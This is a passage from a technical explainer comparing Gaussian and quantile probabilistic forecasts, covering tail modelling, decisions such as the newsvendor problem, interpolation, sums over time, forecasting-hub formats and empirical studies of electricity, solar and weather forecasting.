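| Shape ξ | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile | 0.9999 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 123.3 | 129.5 | 133.4 |
| 0 | 123.7 | 132.9 | 142.1 |
| 0.2 | 124.0 | 138.1 | 160.3 |

The three tails differ by less than 1 GWh at the 0.99 level, so 36 outcomes above the threshold are hardly enough to tell them apart. The difference grows to 27 GWh at the 0.9999 level.

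Browell and Fasiolo (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, combine this tail with quantile regression for the centre. Net load is electricity consumption less the output of small local generators. They forecast it every half-hour for 14 regions of Great Britain, using data from 2014 to 2018. Grid operators there might hold enough reserve for all but four hours a year, which corresponds to a level of about 0.0005. Above the highest reliable quantile, q, at level α, their distribution function is

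F(y) = α + (1 − α) × F_Pareto(y − q)

and the lower tail mirrors it. (The paper prints q + y in place of y − q.) They fit the Pareto part by likelihood, separately from the pinball loss for the centre.

The main decision is where to switch from quantile regression to a Pareto tail. A threshold too near the centre makes the Pareto approximation poor, and one too far out leaves too few outcomes to fit it. Browell and Fasiolo extended quantile regression outwards until cross-validation showed that it was no longer reliable. They switched at the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles in ten regions, and at 0.05 and 0.95 in the other four. Quantile regression alone was miscalibrated below 1% and above 99% in every region, while forecasts with Pareto tails were consistent with calibration.

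They then let σ depend on wind speed, sunshine and expected net load through a GAMLSS equation, and kept ξ constant. At the 0.01% level, this reduced the total upward reserve by about a quarter compared with a fixed σ, although it increased the reserve in 19% of half-hours. This reduction is harder to verify than the calibration at 1%, because an event at the 0.01% level happens in fewer than two half-hours a year in any one region.

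## What can be worked out from each forecast once it is issued?

The person who receives a forecast often needs a number that isn't in it. A grid operator deciding how much power to schedule needs only one quantile if the costs are simple. To find how likely demand is to exceed 115 GWh, the operator needs the distribution function near 115. To estimate how much energy the region will use over a week, the operator needs information that is in neither daily Gaussian forecasts nor daily sets of quantiles.

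### How much to schedule or order

In the newsvendor problem, a seller has to choose an order before knowing demand. Each unit short costs b, and each unit left over costs h. If demand is D and the order is q, the expected cost is

C(q) = b E[max(D − q, 0)] + h E[max(q − D, 0)]

*Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) points out that the seller's expected cost is b + h times the expected pinball loss at the level τ = b/(b + h). The correct quantile at that level minimises this loss, so it is the best order. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) calls it the critical quantile. Fitting this quantile to past demand also minimises the cost the seller would have paid.

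Suppose a GWh of unmet demand costs the operator nine times as much as an unused GWh. To minimize expected cost, the operator should schedule the 9/10 quantile of demand, which is 112.8 GWh for the Gaussian forecast with mean 100 GWh and standard deviation 10 GWh. The expected cost is then 17.5 times the cost of one unused GWh, compared with 39.9 times if the operator schedules the mean.

This decision depends only on the 0.9 quantile, so a forecaster who estimates it well can ignore the other 98 levels and the tails. Huber, Müller and colleagues (2019) write in *A data-driven newsvendor problem* that retailers have traditionally assumed a distribution for demand instead, though they hardly ever know the true one. Assuming the wrong distribution can raise costs considerably. For example, if a battery is needed for the exponential power cuts, and an hour without power costs 99 times as much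 as an unused hour of battery, the best battery lasts 4.61 hours, the true 0.99 quantile. Using the fitted Gaussian's 0.99 quantile, 3.33 hours, raises the expected cost by 29%.

The Gaussian is more convenient when costs change. If the cost of unused power doubles, the best quantile level falls to 9/11, or 0.82, and the operator can calculate the new answer, 109.1 GWh, from the mean and standard deviation. A model trained only for the 0.9 quantile does not provide this new quantile. However, if demand is linear in the predictors and the noise has the same distribution everywhere, Yuan and Wang show that only the intercept depends on the costs, so the forecaster can keep the other coefficients.

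The rule also requires costs proportional to the size of the error. Suppose each scheduled GWh costs 1 and any shortage costs 1,000, however small. The best schedule is then the point in the upper tail where the density equals 0.001 per GWh. For the Gaussian, this is 127.2 GWh, which is its 0.997 quantile. A quantile grid gives a density only after interpolation, and most grids end below the 0.997 level.

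Shops have a further problem because they record sales instead of demand. When a shop sells out, it learns only that demand was at least as large as its stock. If it never stocked more than 12 loaves, its records can't show whether the 0.9 quantile of demand is 14 or 40.

### The chance of passing a threshold

For a Gaussian forecast, the probability that the outcome exceeds a threshold c is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ). The chance that demand exceeds 115 GWh is 1 − Φ(1.5), or 6.7%.

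With quantiles, the user has to find the two that lie on either side of the threshold and interpolate between them. If they are q₁ at level τ₁ and q₂ at level τ₂, linear interpolation gives

F(c) ≈ τ₁ + (τ₂ − τ₁)(c − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁)

The table applies this to the exact quantiles of the demand forecast, so all the errors come from interpolation.

| Threshold | Levels 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Levels 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | Levels 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 | Exact |
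|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 GWh | 34.4% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 110 GWh | 18.8% | 16.4% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 115 GWh | under 10% | under 10% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 130 GWh | under 10% | under 10% | under 1% | 0.13% |

Linear interpolation spreads the probability evenly between two quantiles. Above the median of a bell curve, more of that probability lies near the lower quantile, so the interpolated chance of passing the threshold is too high. A smooth curve is more accurate, but an ordinary cubic spline can turn downwards between the points, which would give some outcomes a negative probability. Monotone cubic interpolation limits the slope at each point so that the curve never falls. With nine quantile levels, it gives a 16.0% chance of exceeding 110 GWh, compared with 16.4% for linear interpolation.

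If the quantiles are right, neither method's error can exceed the probability between the two levels. The largest errors occur when the distribution has gaps or spikes. The shop that sells nothing on 70% of days and 10 units on the rest has a 0.7 quantile of 0 and a 0.8 quantile of 10. Interpolating between them gives a 10% chance of selling between 0 and 10 units, which never happens.

To estimate quantiles beyond the outermost trained levels, the user has to add a tail, such as the generalised Pareto, or retrain the model at more extreme levels. Perez-Diaz and colleagues consider retraining more reliable than extrapolating from a grid of 0.1 to 0.9.

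The missing tails also make it harder to work out the mean, which is the area under the quantile function from 0 to 1. For the exponential power cuts, the longest 10% account for 33% of the mean and the longest 1% for 5.6%. A user with only the nine quantiles therefore has to guess about a third of the expected length of a cut, while the fitted Gaussian gives the mean directly.

### Fitting a distribution to reported quantiles

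Instead of interpolating, a user can choose a family of distributions and find the member that best matches the reported quantiles. For a Gaussian, any two quantiles are enough:

σ = (Q(τ₂) − Q(τ₁)) / (z₂ − z₁) and μ = Q(τ₁) − σz₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the standard normal quantiles at the two levels. If the reported quantiles really came from a Gaussian, this recovers it exactly. If they didn't, the answer depends on which quantiles the user picks. The forecaster who worried about a heatwave reported 90, 100 and 125 GWh at the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the table shows four ways to estimate the chance that demand exceeds 115.

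| Method | Mean and standard deviation | Chance of demand above 115 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | none assumed | 26% |
| Gaussian through the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles | 107.5 and 13.7 | 29% |
| Gaussian through the 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles | 100 and 19.5 | 22% |
| Gaussian with the smallest squared distance to all three | 105 and 13.7 | 23% |

A more flexible family reduces this error. One option is the metalog, which adds terms to the quantile function of the logistic distribution, but an extra term can also fit noise in the reported quantiles.

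Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model*, object that most matching methods ignore sampling error in the reported quantiles. If a team simulates an epidemic 100 times and reports the quantiles of the results, each quantile contains sampling error, and the errors at neighbouring levels are closely related. In large samples, the correlation is 0.94 between the errors in the 0.90 and 0.91 quantiles, but 0.11 between those in the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Ordinary least squares treats each quantile as separate evidence. Wadsworth and Niemi include the sampling error and its correlations in the fit, which also lets them estimate how uncertain the fitted distribution is. They applied the method to influenza forecasts from the 2023–24 season.

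### Sums over time or place

Suppose two independent outcomes each follow a standard normal distribution. Their sum has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and its 0.9 quantile is 1.81. Adding the 0.9 quantiles of the two outcomes, 1.28 each, instead gives 2.56, which the sum exceeds only 3.5% of the time.

Adding the two quantiles would be right if both outcomes were always high or low together. When they are independent, a high value of one often meets an ordinary value of the other. For two jointly normal outcomes with correlation ρ, the sum is normal with mean μ₁ + μ₂ and variance

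σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

| Correlation | 0.9 quantile of the sum of two standard normals |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 2.56 |

The error from adding quantiles grows with the number of terms. If 100 regions have independent demand with mean 100 GWh and standard deviation 10 GWh, their total has a 0.9 quantile of 10,128 GWh. Adding the regional 0.9 quantiles gives 11,282 GWh, so the margin above the mean is ten times too large.

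The sum of the quantiles can be lower than the same quantile of the total, though many people treat it as a safe upper limit. For example, if two products each sell nothing on 70% of days and 10 units on the rest, independently of each other, the 0.6 quantile of each is 0, and so is the sum. But both sell nothing on only 49% of days, so the 0.6 quantile of their total is 10.

The closed form for the sum of Gaussian forecasts requires the correlations between hours, which a mean and a standard deviation for each hour don't include. A 24-hour total requires 276 of them. The forecasts also have to be jointly normal, which is a stronger condition than each being normal. For example, let Y₁ be standard normal, and let a fair coin toss decide whether Y₂ equals Y₁ or −Y₁. Both are standard normal and their correlation is zero, but their sum is exactly zero half the time, and its 0.9 quantile is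 1.68, compared with 1.81 if they were jointly normal.

For quantile forecasts, there is no formula for the distribution of the sum. The mean of the sum is easier to find, because means add whatever the dependence between the variables. The user can estimate each variable's mean from its quantile function and add the results, though the problem with missing tails still applies.

### Events that depend on a whole path

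Suppose demand has a 10% chance of exceeding 112.8 GWh on each of the next seven days. Even perfect daily forecasts do not determine the chance that demand exceeds that level at least once in the week, as the table shows.

| How the days are related | At least one day above 112.8 GWh | All seven days above |
|---|---|---|
| All days are high or low together | 10% | 10% |
| Independent | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
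| Never more than one high day in the week | 70% | 0% |

Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove a general version of this. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution combines the distributions for the separate steps with a copula, a function that describes only how the steps depend on each other. The same distributions for the steps are compatible with infinitely many copulas. Perez-Diaz and colleagues compare two extreme ones, in which two outcomes always move together or always move in opposite directions. These give different probabilities for sums, maxima and threshold crossings, even though the distribution for each step is the same. The argument applies to both Gaussians and quantiles, and better forecasts of the individual steps don't supply the missing dependence.

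Assuming that the steps are independent is usually a mistake for demand, because a heatwave raises it for days in a row. A user can add a more realistic dependence with a Gaussian copula:

1. Convert each past outcome to its PIT value, and convert that to the corresponding standard normal quantile.
2. Estimate the correlations between steps from these values.
3. Draw a set of standard normal numbers with those correlations, one for each future step.
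4. Convert each number to a level with Φ, and read off the quantile at that level from that step's forecast.
5. Repeat many times, and count the share of paths in which the event occurs.

Suppose the numbers drawn for two days are 1.0 and 0.6, which correspond to levels of 0.841 and 0.726. If both days have the worried forecaster's quantiles, linear interpolation gives a path of 121.3 and 114.1 GWh.

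The Gaussian copula tends to underestimate how often extremes occur together, and a copula based on Student's t distribution is one remedy. Ensemble copula coupling, a method from weather forecasting, takes the dependence from a set of weather runs. If a run has the highest temperature on Monday and the third highest on Tuesday, it is assigned the highest demand drawn for Monday and the third highest for Tuesday. Any mistakes in how the runs link the two days carry over to the demand forecast.

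Some models produce paths directly, for example by drawing a value for tomorrow, feeding it back in as if it had happened, and drawing a value for the day after. The user can then estimate an event's probability by counting the paths in which it occurs, but the estimate is rough if there are few paths. With 100 paths, an estimated probability of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in none of the paths about nine times out of ten. *New Data-Driven Probabilistic Forecasting Methods with Applications in Energy Systems* (González Ordiano, 2019) develops methods for converting quantile regressions into paths, partly because some scheduling software needs them as input.

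Separate 95% intervals for each hour also don't form a 95% band for the whole day. If the hours were independent, 24 correct 95% intervals would all contain their outcomes on only 29% of days. The Bonferroni correction guarantees at least 95% coverage for the whole day under any dependence by allowing each hour a miss rate of 5%/24. Each interval then runs from about the 0.001 to the 0.999 quantile, which are more extreme than the levels quantile forecasts usually include. For a Gaussian forecast, the interval extends 3.08 standard deviations either side of the mean instead of 1.96. The corrected intervals are wider than necessary when the hours are strongly related.

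### What forecasting hubs ask for

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions from many teams in the United States. It asked for 23 quantiles: 0.01, 0.025, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. These give the median and 11 central intervals, with nominal coverage from 10% to 98%. For some targets, the Hub asked for only seven quantiles.

Earlier influenza challenges asked for the probability of each of a fixed set of bins. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for quantiles instead because weekly deaths varied enormously between states and over time, and nobody could design sensible bins quickly. Quantiles don't require teams to guess the range in advance. Gaussian parameters would have taken even less space, but would have forced every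 team to submit a symmetric distribution.

The hub scores these forecasts with the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the de facto standard in the field. For a central interval from l to u that should miss a share α of the outcomes, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) max(y − u, 0)

The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the median m:

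WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½)

If the outcome is 115, the demand forecast's 80% interval, which is 25.6 GWh wide, misses by 2.2, so its score is 25.6 + 10 × 2.2 = 47.5. Combining this with the median's score gives a weighted score of (7.5 + 0.1 × 47.5)/1.5 = 8.17, the same as the pinball approximation to the CRPS at the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Writing the weighted score in terms of intervals lets organisers split it into parts. Here 1.7 comes from the width of the interval and 6.5 from forecasting too low.

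The hub's 23 levels are spaced more closely near 0 and 1, where losses are small, so for the same forecast and outcome they give 8.76, still well below the exact CRPS of 9.94.

The format rules out the log score because outcomes can fall in a tail that nobody reported. Even a perfectly calibrated team that forecasts for more than 50 states and territories will see about one outcome a week outside its 98% intervals. Bracher and colleagues also argue that rewarding near misses suits public health. They compare two forecasts of hospital beds, the first with mean 60 and standard deviation 31 and the second with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. If 190 patients arrive, the log score is better for the first forecast, but the weighted interval score, where lower is better, is 105.3 for the first and 88.9 for the second (as given in their 2022 correction). A planner preparing for the 0.95 quantile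 would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second.

Like the CRPS, the weighted interval score has the disadvantage of penalizing teams only slightly for reporting tails that are too light. Among 26 models from the 2016–17 influenza challenge, two had good weighted interval scores but exceptionally poor log scores, because their central forecasts were accurate and their distributions were too narrow.

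Quantiles for separate weeks also can't show when an epidemic will peak, or how high. *FluSight 2025-2026*, the influenza forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), therefore collects peak week and peak size as separate targets. It is also piloting sampled paths that link the weeks, with exactly 100 for each place. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, which carries on the earlier hub's work, still requires quantiles for hospital admissions and accepts paths as an option. Both use the hubverse, a shared set of data formats. Hubverse's *Model output* explains that only the sample format can record how weeks or places depend on each other. A hubverse worked example uses a copula to rebuild samples from submitted quantiles, but CDC asks influenza teams not to submit samples drawn solely from their quantile forecasts.

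## Which has forecast better in electricity, solar and weather studies?

Quantile forecasts have done better for solar power, rain and wind speed, and Gaussian forecasts for national electricity demand. For temperature the two are nearly tied. Except for rain, the margin is usually 1% to 3% of the CRPS or pinball loss, which is often less than the gain from better inputs. Few of the studies gave both methods the same inputs and the same amount of tuning, so the margins may partly reflect how each comparison was designed.

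### Solar power

Mayer and colleagues forecast the next day's output of seven Hungarian solar plants in 15-minute steps, training on data from 2019 to 2022 and testing on 2023. Every method started from the same 51 weather forecasts, which a physical model of the panels and inverters converted into 51 power forecasts. Each method had to supply 51 quantiles, so none gained an advantage by using more. All the Gaussian forecasts were censored at zero and at plant capacity.

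In the table, all columns except the improvement are percentages of the plants' average daytime output.

| Forecast | CRPS | Improvement on raw ensemble | Reliability error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 21.33 | | 7.63 | 36.14 |
| Gaussian, linear | 18.95 | 11.1% | 1.66 | 32.54 |
| Gaussian network | 18.58 | 12.9% | 1.97 | 33.22 |
| Linear quantile regression | 18.65 | 12.6% | 0.46 | 31.64 |
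| Quantile network | 18.18 | 14.7% | 0.44 | 32.09 |
| Bernstein quantile network | 18.19 | 14.7% | 0.83 | 32.48 |

The CRPS equals the reliability error minus the resolution, plus a constant that depends only on the outcomes (49.83 here). The reliability error penalizes miscalibration. Resolution measures how much information the forecast adds to the long-run distribution, and it is closely related to sharpness. The Gaussian network's reliability error is 1.53 points higher than the quantile network's and its resolution is 1.13 points higher, so its CRPS is 0.40 points, or about 2%, worse.

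The Gaussian network's better resolution isn't necessarily a sign of skill, because the raw ensemble has the best resolution in the table and is badly overconfident. At every time of day, the ensemble's 96% intervals contained at most about 67% of outcomes.

The quantile networks outperformed the Gaussian networks mostly in the outer parts of the distribution. Mayer and colleagues ran significance tests for 287 combinations of plant and time of day. The quantile network had a significantly lower CRPS than the Gaussian network in 77% of them, but a significantly lower absolute error of the median in only 6%. The Gaussian network did about as well between the 0.2 and 0.7 quantile levels and worse towards both ends.

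A sample week at one plant suggests why. On mornings when clear skies were forecast, the Gaussian models produced narrow intervals, while the quantile models produced intervals that extended far down towards low output. Unexpected cloud can cut a plant's output severely, but nothing can raise it much above the clear-sky level. The predictive distribution should therefore have a long lower tail, and fitting the Gaussians by minimum CRPS did little to account for it.

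The comparison has a flaw that favours the quantile networks. An automatic search tried 100 settings for each type of quantile network at each plant, while the Gaussian network had one fixed design. The Gaussian network had about 1,100 weights, with hidden layers of 15, 10 and 10 units, and stopped training after six rounds without improvement. The plain quantile networks that the search selected had 2,100 to 40,000 weights and stopped after 30 to 48 such rounds. However, the Gaussian forecasts benefited from averaging ten separately trained networks.

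Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole result, since linear quantile regression was not tuned and its reliability error was less than a third of any Gaussian model's. Network size doesn't seem decisive either. The quantile network selected at Újkígyós had only about 3,000 weights, yet its 2.7% margin over the Gaussian network was the largest of all.

The quantile networks performed best at all seven plants, but the plants are in one small country and share much of their weather, and the test covered only one year. Mayer and colleagues had four full years of training data, and they suggest that Gaussian-type models may do better when data are scarce.

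### Electricity demand

Chęć and colleagues forecast hourly demand a day ahead in Germany, Poland and New England, and tested their forecasts over the five years to the end of 2025. The main input was either the grid operator's point forecast or a version of it corrected by a lasso regression with 175 predictors. The correction cut the average absolute error by 31% in Germany, 32% in Poland and 68% in New England.

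The table shows the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles with the corrected forecast as input. The full set of predictors adds earlier demand and demand forecasts, temperature and the day of the week.

| Forecast | Germany | Poland | New England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, demand forecast only | 505.4 | 124.6 | 55.3 |
| Gaussian, demand forecast only | 505.6 | 124.4 | 56.1 |
| Quantile regression, all predictors | 497.7 | 122.1 | 54.3 |
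| Gaussian, all predictors, constant spread | 488.2 | 118.7 | 54.4 |
| Gaussian, all predictors, varying spread | 484.6 | 119.1 | 53.7 |
| Gaussian from boosted trees, all predictors | 506.4 | 126.6 | 58.0 |

With all the predictors, the Gaussian with a varying spread beat quantile regression by 2.6% in Germany, 2.5% in Poland and 1.2% in New England. On the 20 most extreme percentiles, it won by 3.3%, 4.2% and 2.2%. No competing method beat it significantly in any market.

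When the demand forecast was the only input, the two approaches tied in Germany and Poland, and quantile regression was 1.5% better in New England. The Gaussian's advantage appeared only with more predictors, so something other than the normal shape must explain it.

Estimation noise explains part of the 2.6% gap in Germany. If the spread is constant, fitting k coefficients separately at every quantile level to n observations raises the average pinball loss by a fraction of about k/n, whatever the shape of the errors. With 14 coefficients and 1,456 days, that is 1%. A normal distribution around a least-squares mean raises the loss by about half as much when the errors are normal, so noise accounts for roughly half a percentage point of the gap. With the demand forecast as the only input, there are two coefficients and the noise is negligible for both approaches.

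The form of the model probably matters more. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, so the effect of temperature is curved. The mean of the Gaussian model could follow a smooth curve in temperature, but the quantile regression could only fit a straight line. Even with a constant spread, the Gaussian model beat quantile regression by 1.9% in Germany and 2.8% in Poland. The quantiles of that constant-spread model are parallel copies of one curve, and quantile regression could have matched them if it had been given the same curve.

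A lasso penalty may also have handicapped quantile regression. Chęć and colleagues fitted it with a function from the Python package scikit-learn that adds this penalty by default, and they don't mention switching it off. At the default strength, raising a coefficient by one unit adds 1 to the objective. For a day-of-the-week coefficient, that same change can lower the average pinball loss by at most 1/7, because it affects only a seventh of the observations. If they left the penalty on, it would have set every day-of-the-week coefficient to zero.

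Either handicap would matter more when the input forecast is poor, because the model then has more errors to correct. With the operator's uncorrected forecast as input in New England, quantile regression scored 74.1 and the Gaussian with a varying spread scored 61.0, which is 18% lower.

The last row of the table also shows a Gaussian forecast, from NGBoost, which builds boosted trees for the mean and the standard deviation. Chęć and colleagues ran it with default settings, and it did worse than linear quantile regression in all three markets.

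### What explains the opposite results?

In both studies, the method with the more flexible link between predictors and forecast did better. The solar study tuned its quantile networks thoroughly but did not tune its Gaussian network. The demand study modelled the effect of temperature as a curve in its Gaussian model but as a straight line in its quantile regression. Neither study isolates the effect of choosing quantiles rather than a Gaussian.

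The shape of the errors still seems to explain some of the difference. A single solar plant's output has a hard upper limit and drops suddenly when clouds arrive. The quantile models gained most at the outer levels, where the shape of the distribution matters most. Errors in national demand seem closer to normal, since replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t or a Johnson's SU changed the loss by at most about half a percent in any market.

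The studies also trained each model on different amounts of data. Mayer and colleagues pooled all times of day for each solar plant, which gave their quantile models about 70,000 training rows. Chęć and colleagues fitted each hour of the day separately, on 1,456 rows. Neighbouring quarter-hours share the same weather, so the solar rows contain less information than their number suggests, but the demand study still had much less data for estimating each percentile.

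Better inputs improved the forecasts more than the choice between quantile regression and a Gaussian forecast did. Correcting the operator's point forecast, which was used as an input, cut the loss of quantile regression by 7% in Germany and 27% in New England.

### Temperature

The normal distribution is still the most popular choice for correcting temperature ensembles, according to *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026).

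In an early test, *Do probabilistic medium-range temperature forecasts need to allow for non-normality?* (Jewson, 2003) compared normal distributions with a more flexible alternative, using one year of forecasts for London's Heathrow airport, up to ten days ahead. The mean and spread of the normal distributions depended on the ensemble. The flexible method put a small bell curve around each of the 51 corrected ensemble members and added them up, which can produce skew or several peaks. The likelihoods were almost identical. The flexible method was slightly better at the longest lead times, but the difference could not be distinguished from chance.

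Jewson concluded that either the errors are close to normal, or they aren't and the ensemble can't predict how they differ. One year of observations from one station was too little for a useful test on new data, so Jewson compared the models on the data used to fit them. That usually favours the more flexible model, so the finding that it did no better is more convincing.

A larger study in France, *Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts Using Quantile Regression Forests and Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (Taillardat, Mestre and colleagues, 2016), compared a Gaussian regression with two quantile regression forests. It used four years of data from 87 weather stations and forecast up to 54 hours ahead. One forest used only the month and summaries of the temperature ensemble, and the other added other weather variables, for more than 40 predictors in all. The table shows the CRPS of the 36-hour forecasts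 at two airports, in degrees Celsius.

| Forecast | Lyon | Paris-Orly |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.221 | 0.851 |
| Gaussian regression | 0.804 | 0.694 |
| Forest, temperature predictors only | 0.828 | 0.703 |
| Forest, many weather variables | 0.790 | 0.671 |

Averaged over all stations, the Gaussian regression and the smaller forest scored very similarly at every lead time, and the larger forest was better than both. The improvement therefore came from the extra predictors. The Gaussian regression used only three summaries of the temperature forecasts, but a Gaussian network or a boosted Gaussian model could have used all 40 predictors.

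The forests had another advantage for people reading the forecasts. When the ensemble split into a warm group and a cold group, a forest could keep both peaks, while the Gaussian put its most likely value between them. Taillardat and colleagues show a few such days but warn that single cases can't settle which method is better.

*Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (Brettin and Zanna, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test at many stations. At each of 1,501 weather stations, Brettin and Zanna trained a Gaussian network and a 19-level quantile network, with the same size and learning rate, to estimate the distribution of daily maximum temperature. Each station had at least 30 years of training data and 1,107 to 1,827 test days. The inputs were air pressure and the heights of two pressure levels on the same day, so the networks did not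 forecast ahead.

The quantile network had the lower CRPS at 836 stations (56%), but the difference was statistically significant at only 19. The significance test was weak, however. Brettin and Zanna resampled the test days 100 times for each network and compared every average for one network with every average for the other. Most of these comparisons involve different sets of days, so a run of days that were hard for both networks doesn't cancel out. A test on the daily differences would probably have found more significant results, in one direction or the other.

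The difference between the networks was clearer in calibration. The quantile network was better calibrated at 278 of the 350 stations in North and South America. Its PIT histogram was consistent with a flat one at 55 stations, compared with 11 for the Gaussian network, so both networks failed this test at most stations.

The quantile network improved most on the Gaussian in the southeastern United States and Alaska. In Tampa and Sacramento, its winter distributions had a longer tail towards cold days. The Gaussian did better in much of Southeast Asia, Siberia and the Indian subcontinent. Brettin and Zanna found that the Gaussian compared best with the quantile network where the inputs explained either almost all of the variation in temperature or almost none. Where they explained between 30% and 70%, the quantile network had the lower CRPS at 73% of stations.

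Flexible shapes have also forecast temperature better than a normal distribution. *Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach* compares three outputs on the same network for 229 European stations: a normal distribution, a Bernstein quantile function, and a normalizing flow, which transforms a normal distribution into another shape through a series of increasing functions. The flow was the best calibrated, and the normal version's forecasts were too wide. Each version used one model for all stations and lead times, so it had far more data for learning a shape than a single-station model would.

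### Rain and wind

Brettin and Zanna also tested their networks on satellite measurements of rainfall, with about 176,000 training samples and 22,000 test samples. The quantile network was clearly better than the Gaussian network, which had the worst CRPS of all the methods, worse even than a network that gave a single number with no uncertainty. The quantile network's advantage was already consistent in samples of 500.

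A plain Gaussian fits rainfall poorly because rainfall is often exactly zero, is never negative and has a long upper tail. Weather forecasters who fit a distribution to rainfall normally use a skewed one censored at zero. If quantile regression beats a plain Gaussian on rainfall, that doesn't show it would beat a more suitable fitted distribution.

In *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017) compared forest-based and distribution-based forecasts of six-hour rainfall in France. They added a parametric heavy tail to the forests, because a forest can't forecast more rain than the largest amount in its training data. The combination was competitive with distribution-based methods and appeared to help most for heavy rain.

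The 2016 French study found a clearer advantage for forests in forecasting wind speed than temperature. Averaged over the stations, even the forest that used only wind predictors and the month beat the fitted distribution, a normal distribution for the square root of wind speed, cut off at zero. Taillardat and colleagues chose this distribution after trying four, but it still fitted light winds badly. They attribute the difference from temperature to the difficulty of finding a good distribution for wind. At Paris-Orly, 24 hours ahead, however, the fitted distribution did better than the smaller forest, scoring 0.630 metres per second against 0.656.

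Neither approach has been clearly better at forecasting wind gusts. Schulz and Lerch compared similar neural networks that output a truncated logistic distribution, a Bernstein quantile function or a binned forecast. All three beat the simpler methods, and much of the improvement came from using weather variables other than gusts.

### Competitions and electricity prices

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 helped bring quantiles into energy forecasting. Entrants in each of its four tracks had to submit 99 percentiles, which were scored with pinball loss. Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, credits the competition with shifting research on electricity prices from point forecasts towards quantiles.

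The top two teams in the price track used variants of quantile regression averaging, a method that Nowotarski and Weron had recently introduced. It is ordinary quantile regression with point forecasts from several models as the predictors. The regression estimates a weight for each model at each quantile level, without requiring a probabilistic model of prices. In the demand study by Chęć and colleagues, the simplest case of this method, quantile regression with a single input, tied with a Gaussian in two of the three markets. The method's success with prices may be due as much to combining several forecasts, and to the spikes in electricity prices, as to using quantiles.

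Quantile regression tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. Uniejewski fitted the regressions to 182 days of data with up to five point forecasts as predictors. With five predictors, the under-coverage formula of Bai and colleagues gives about 87.5% coverage for a 90% interval, even if the market doesn't change. Uniejewski's data run through the pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, when the market did change, so the real shortfall was probably larger.

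Uniejewski's remedy is to smooth the pinball loss, which usually widens the intervals. Smoothing with a bell curve of width H has the same effect on the target as adding independent normal noise with standard deviation H to every outcome. For 182 days, the paper's rule sets H to about 0.37 standard deviations of the errors. If the errors are normal, this widens the intervals by about 7% and raises coverage from 87.5% to almost exactly 90%. The match is a coincidence of the sample size and the number of predictors, and a forecaster with more data or fewer predictors would get intervals that are too wide.

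Boosted quantile models did well in the 2020 M5 Uncertainty Competition, which used Walmart sales data. About 30,000 of the roughly 43,000 series each covered one product in one shop, and many of those were zero on most days. A Gaussian was unlikely to forecast these well, but a negative binomial or Tweedie distribution would have been more competitive. The result is therefore weak evidence against parametric forecasts in general, though it is sometimes cited as such.

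Both competitions also scored entries with pinball loss at fixed quantile levels, so teams that trained on pinball loss were optimising the score used to judge them. Teams that fitted a distribution by maximum likelihood were optimising a different score, which would have made their forecasts less accurate wherever the assumed shape was wrong.

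## Which works better in neural networks trained on many time series?

Quantile outputs have mostly beaten a single Gaussian in these networks, but Student's t distributions and mixtures have done about as well. Each network learns one set of weights from hundreds to millions of series, so it has far more data than the demand regressions did. Most of the newest models output nine quantiles, partly because quantiles are easier to train at large scale.

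### One network for one collection of series

Among early recurrent networks, DeepAR outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next step and builds sample paths one step at a time, while MQ-RNN outputs every quantile for every future step in a single pass. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on a newer model, places both in a generation of networks that forecasters had to train separately for each dataset.

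Chen and colleagues compared quantile and Gaussian outputs for their temporal convolutional network on data from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, and on three public datasets. The Gaussian version had a higher pinball loss, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Dataset | Extra loss at the median | Extra loss at the 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Product demand, October 2018 | 6% | 11% |
| Product demand, November 2018 | 3% | 25% |
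| Warehouse shipments, October 2018 | 8% | 4% |
| Warehouse shipments, November 2018 | 31% | 36% |
| Electricity use of 370 customers | 9% | 34% |
| Traffic in 963 road lanes | 22% | 23% |
| Monthly demand for spare parts | 17% | 1% |

The quantile version was more accurate in every comparison, but it had been trained on pinball loss at the same two levels, the median and 0.9. Skew also puts the Gaussian at a disadvantage at the median, because its median equals its mean, and the mean of skewed sales lies above their median. The gaps at the 0.9 level were much wider in November, which includes China's largest shopping festival, than in October.

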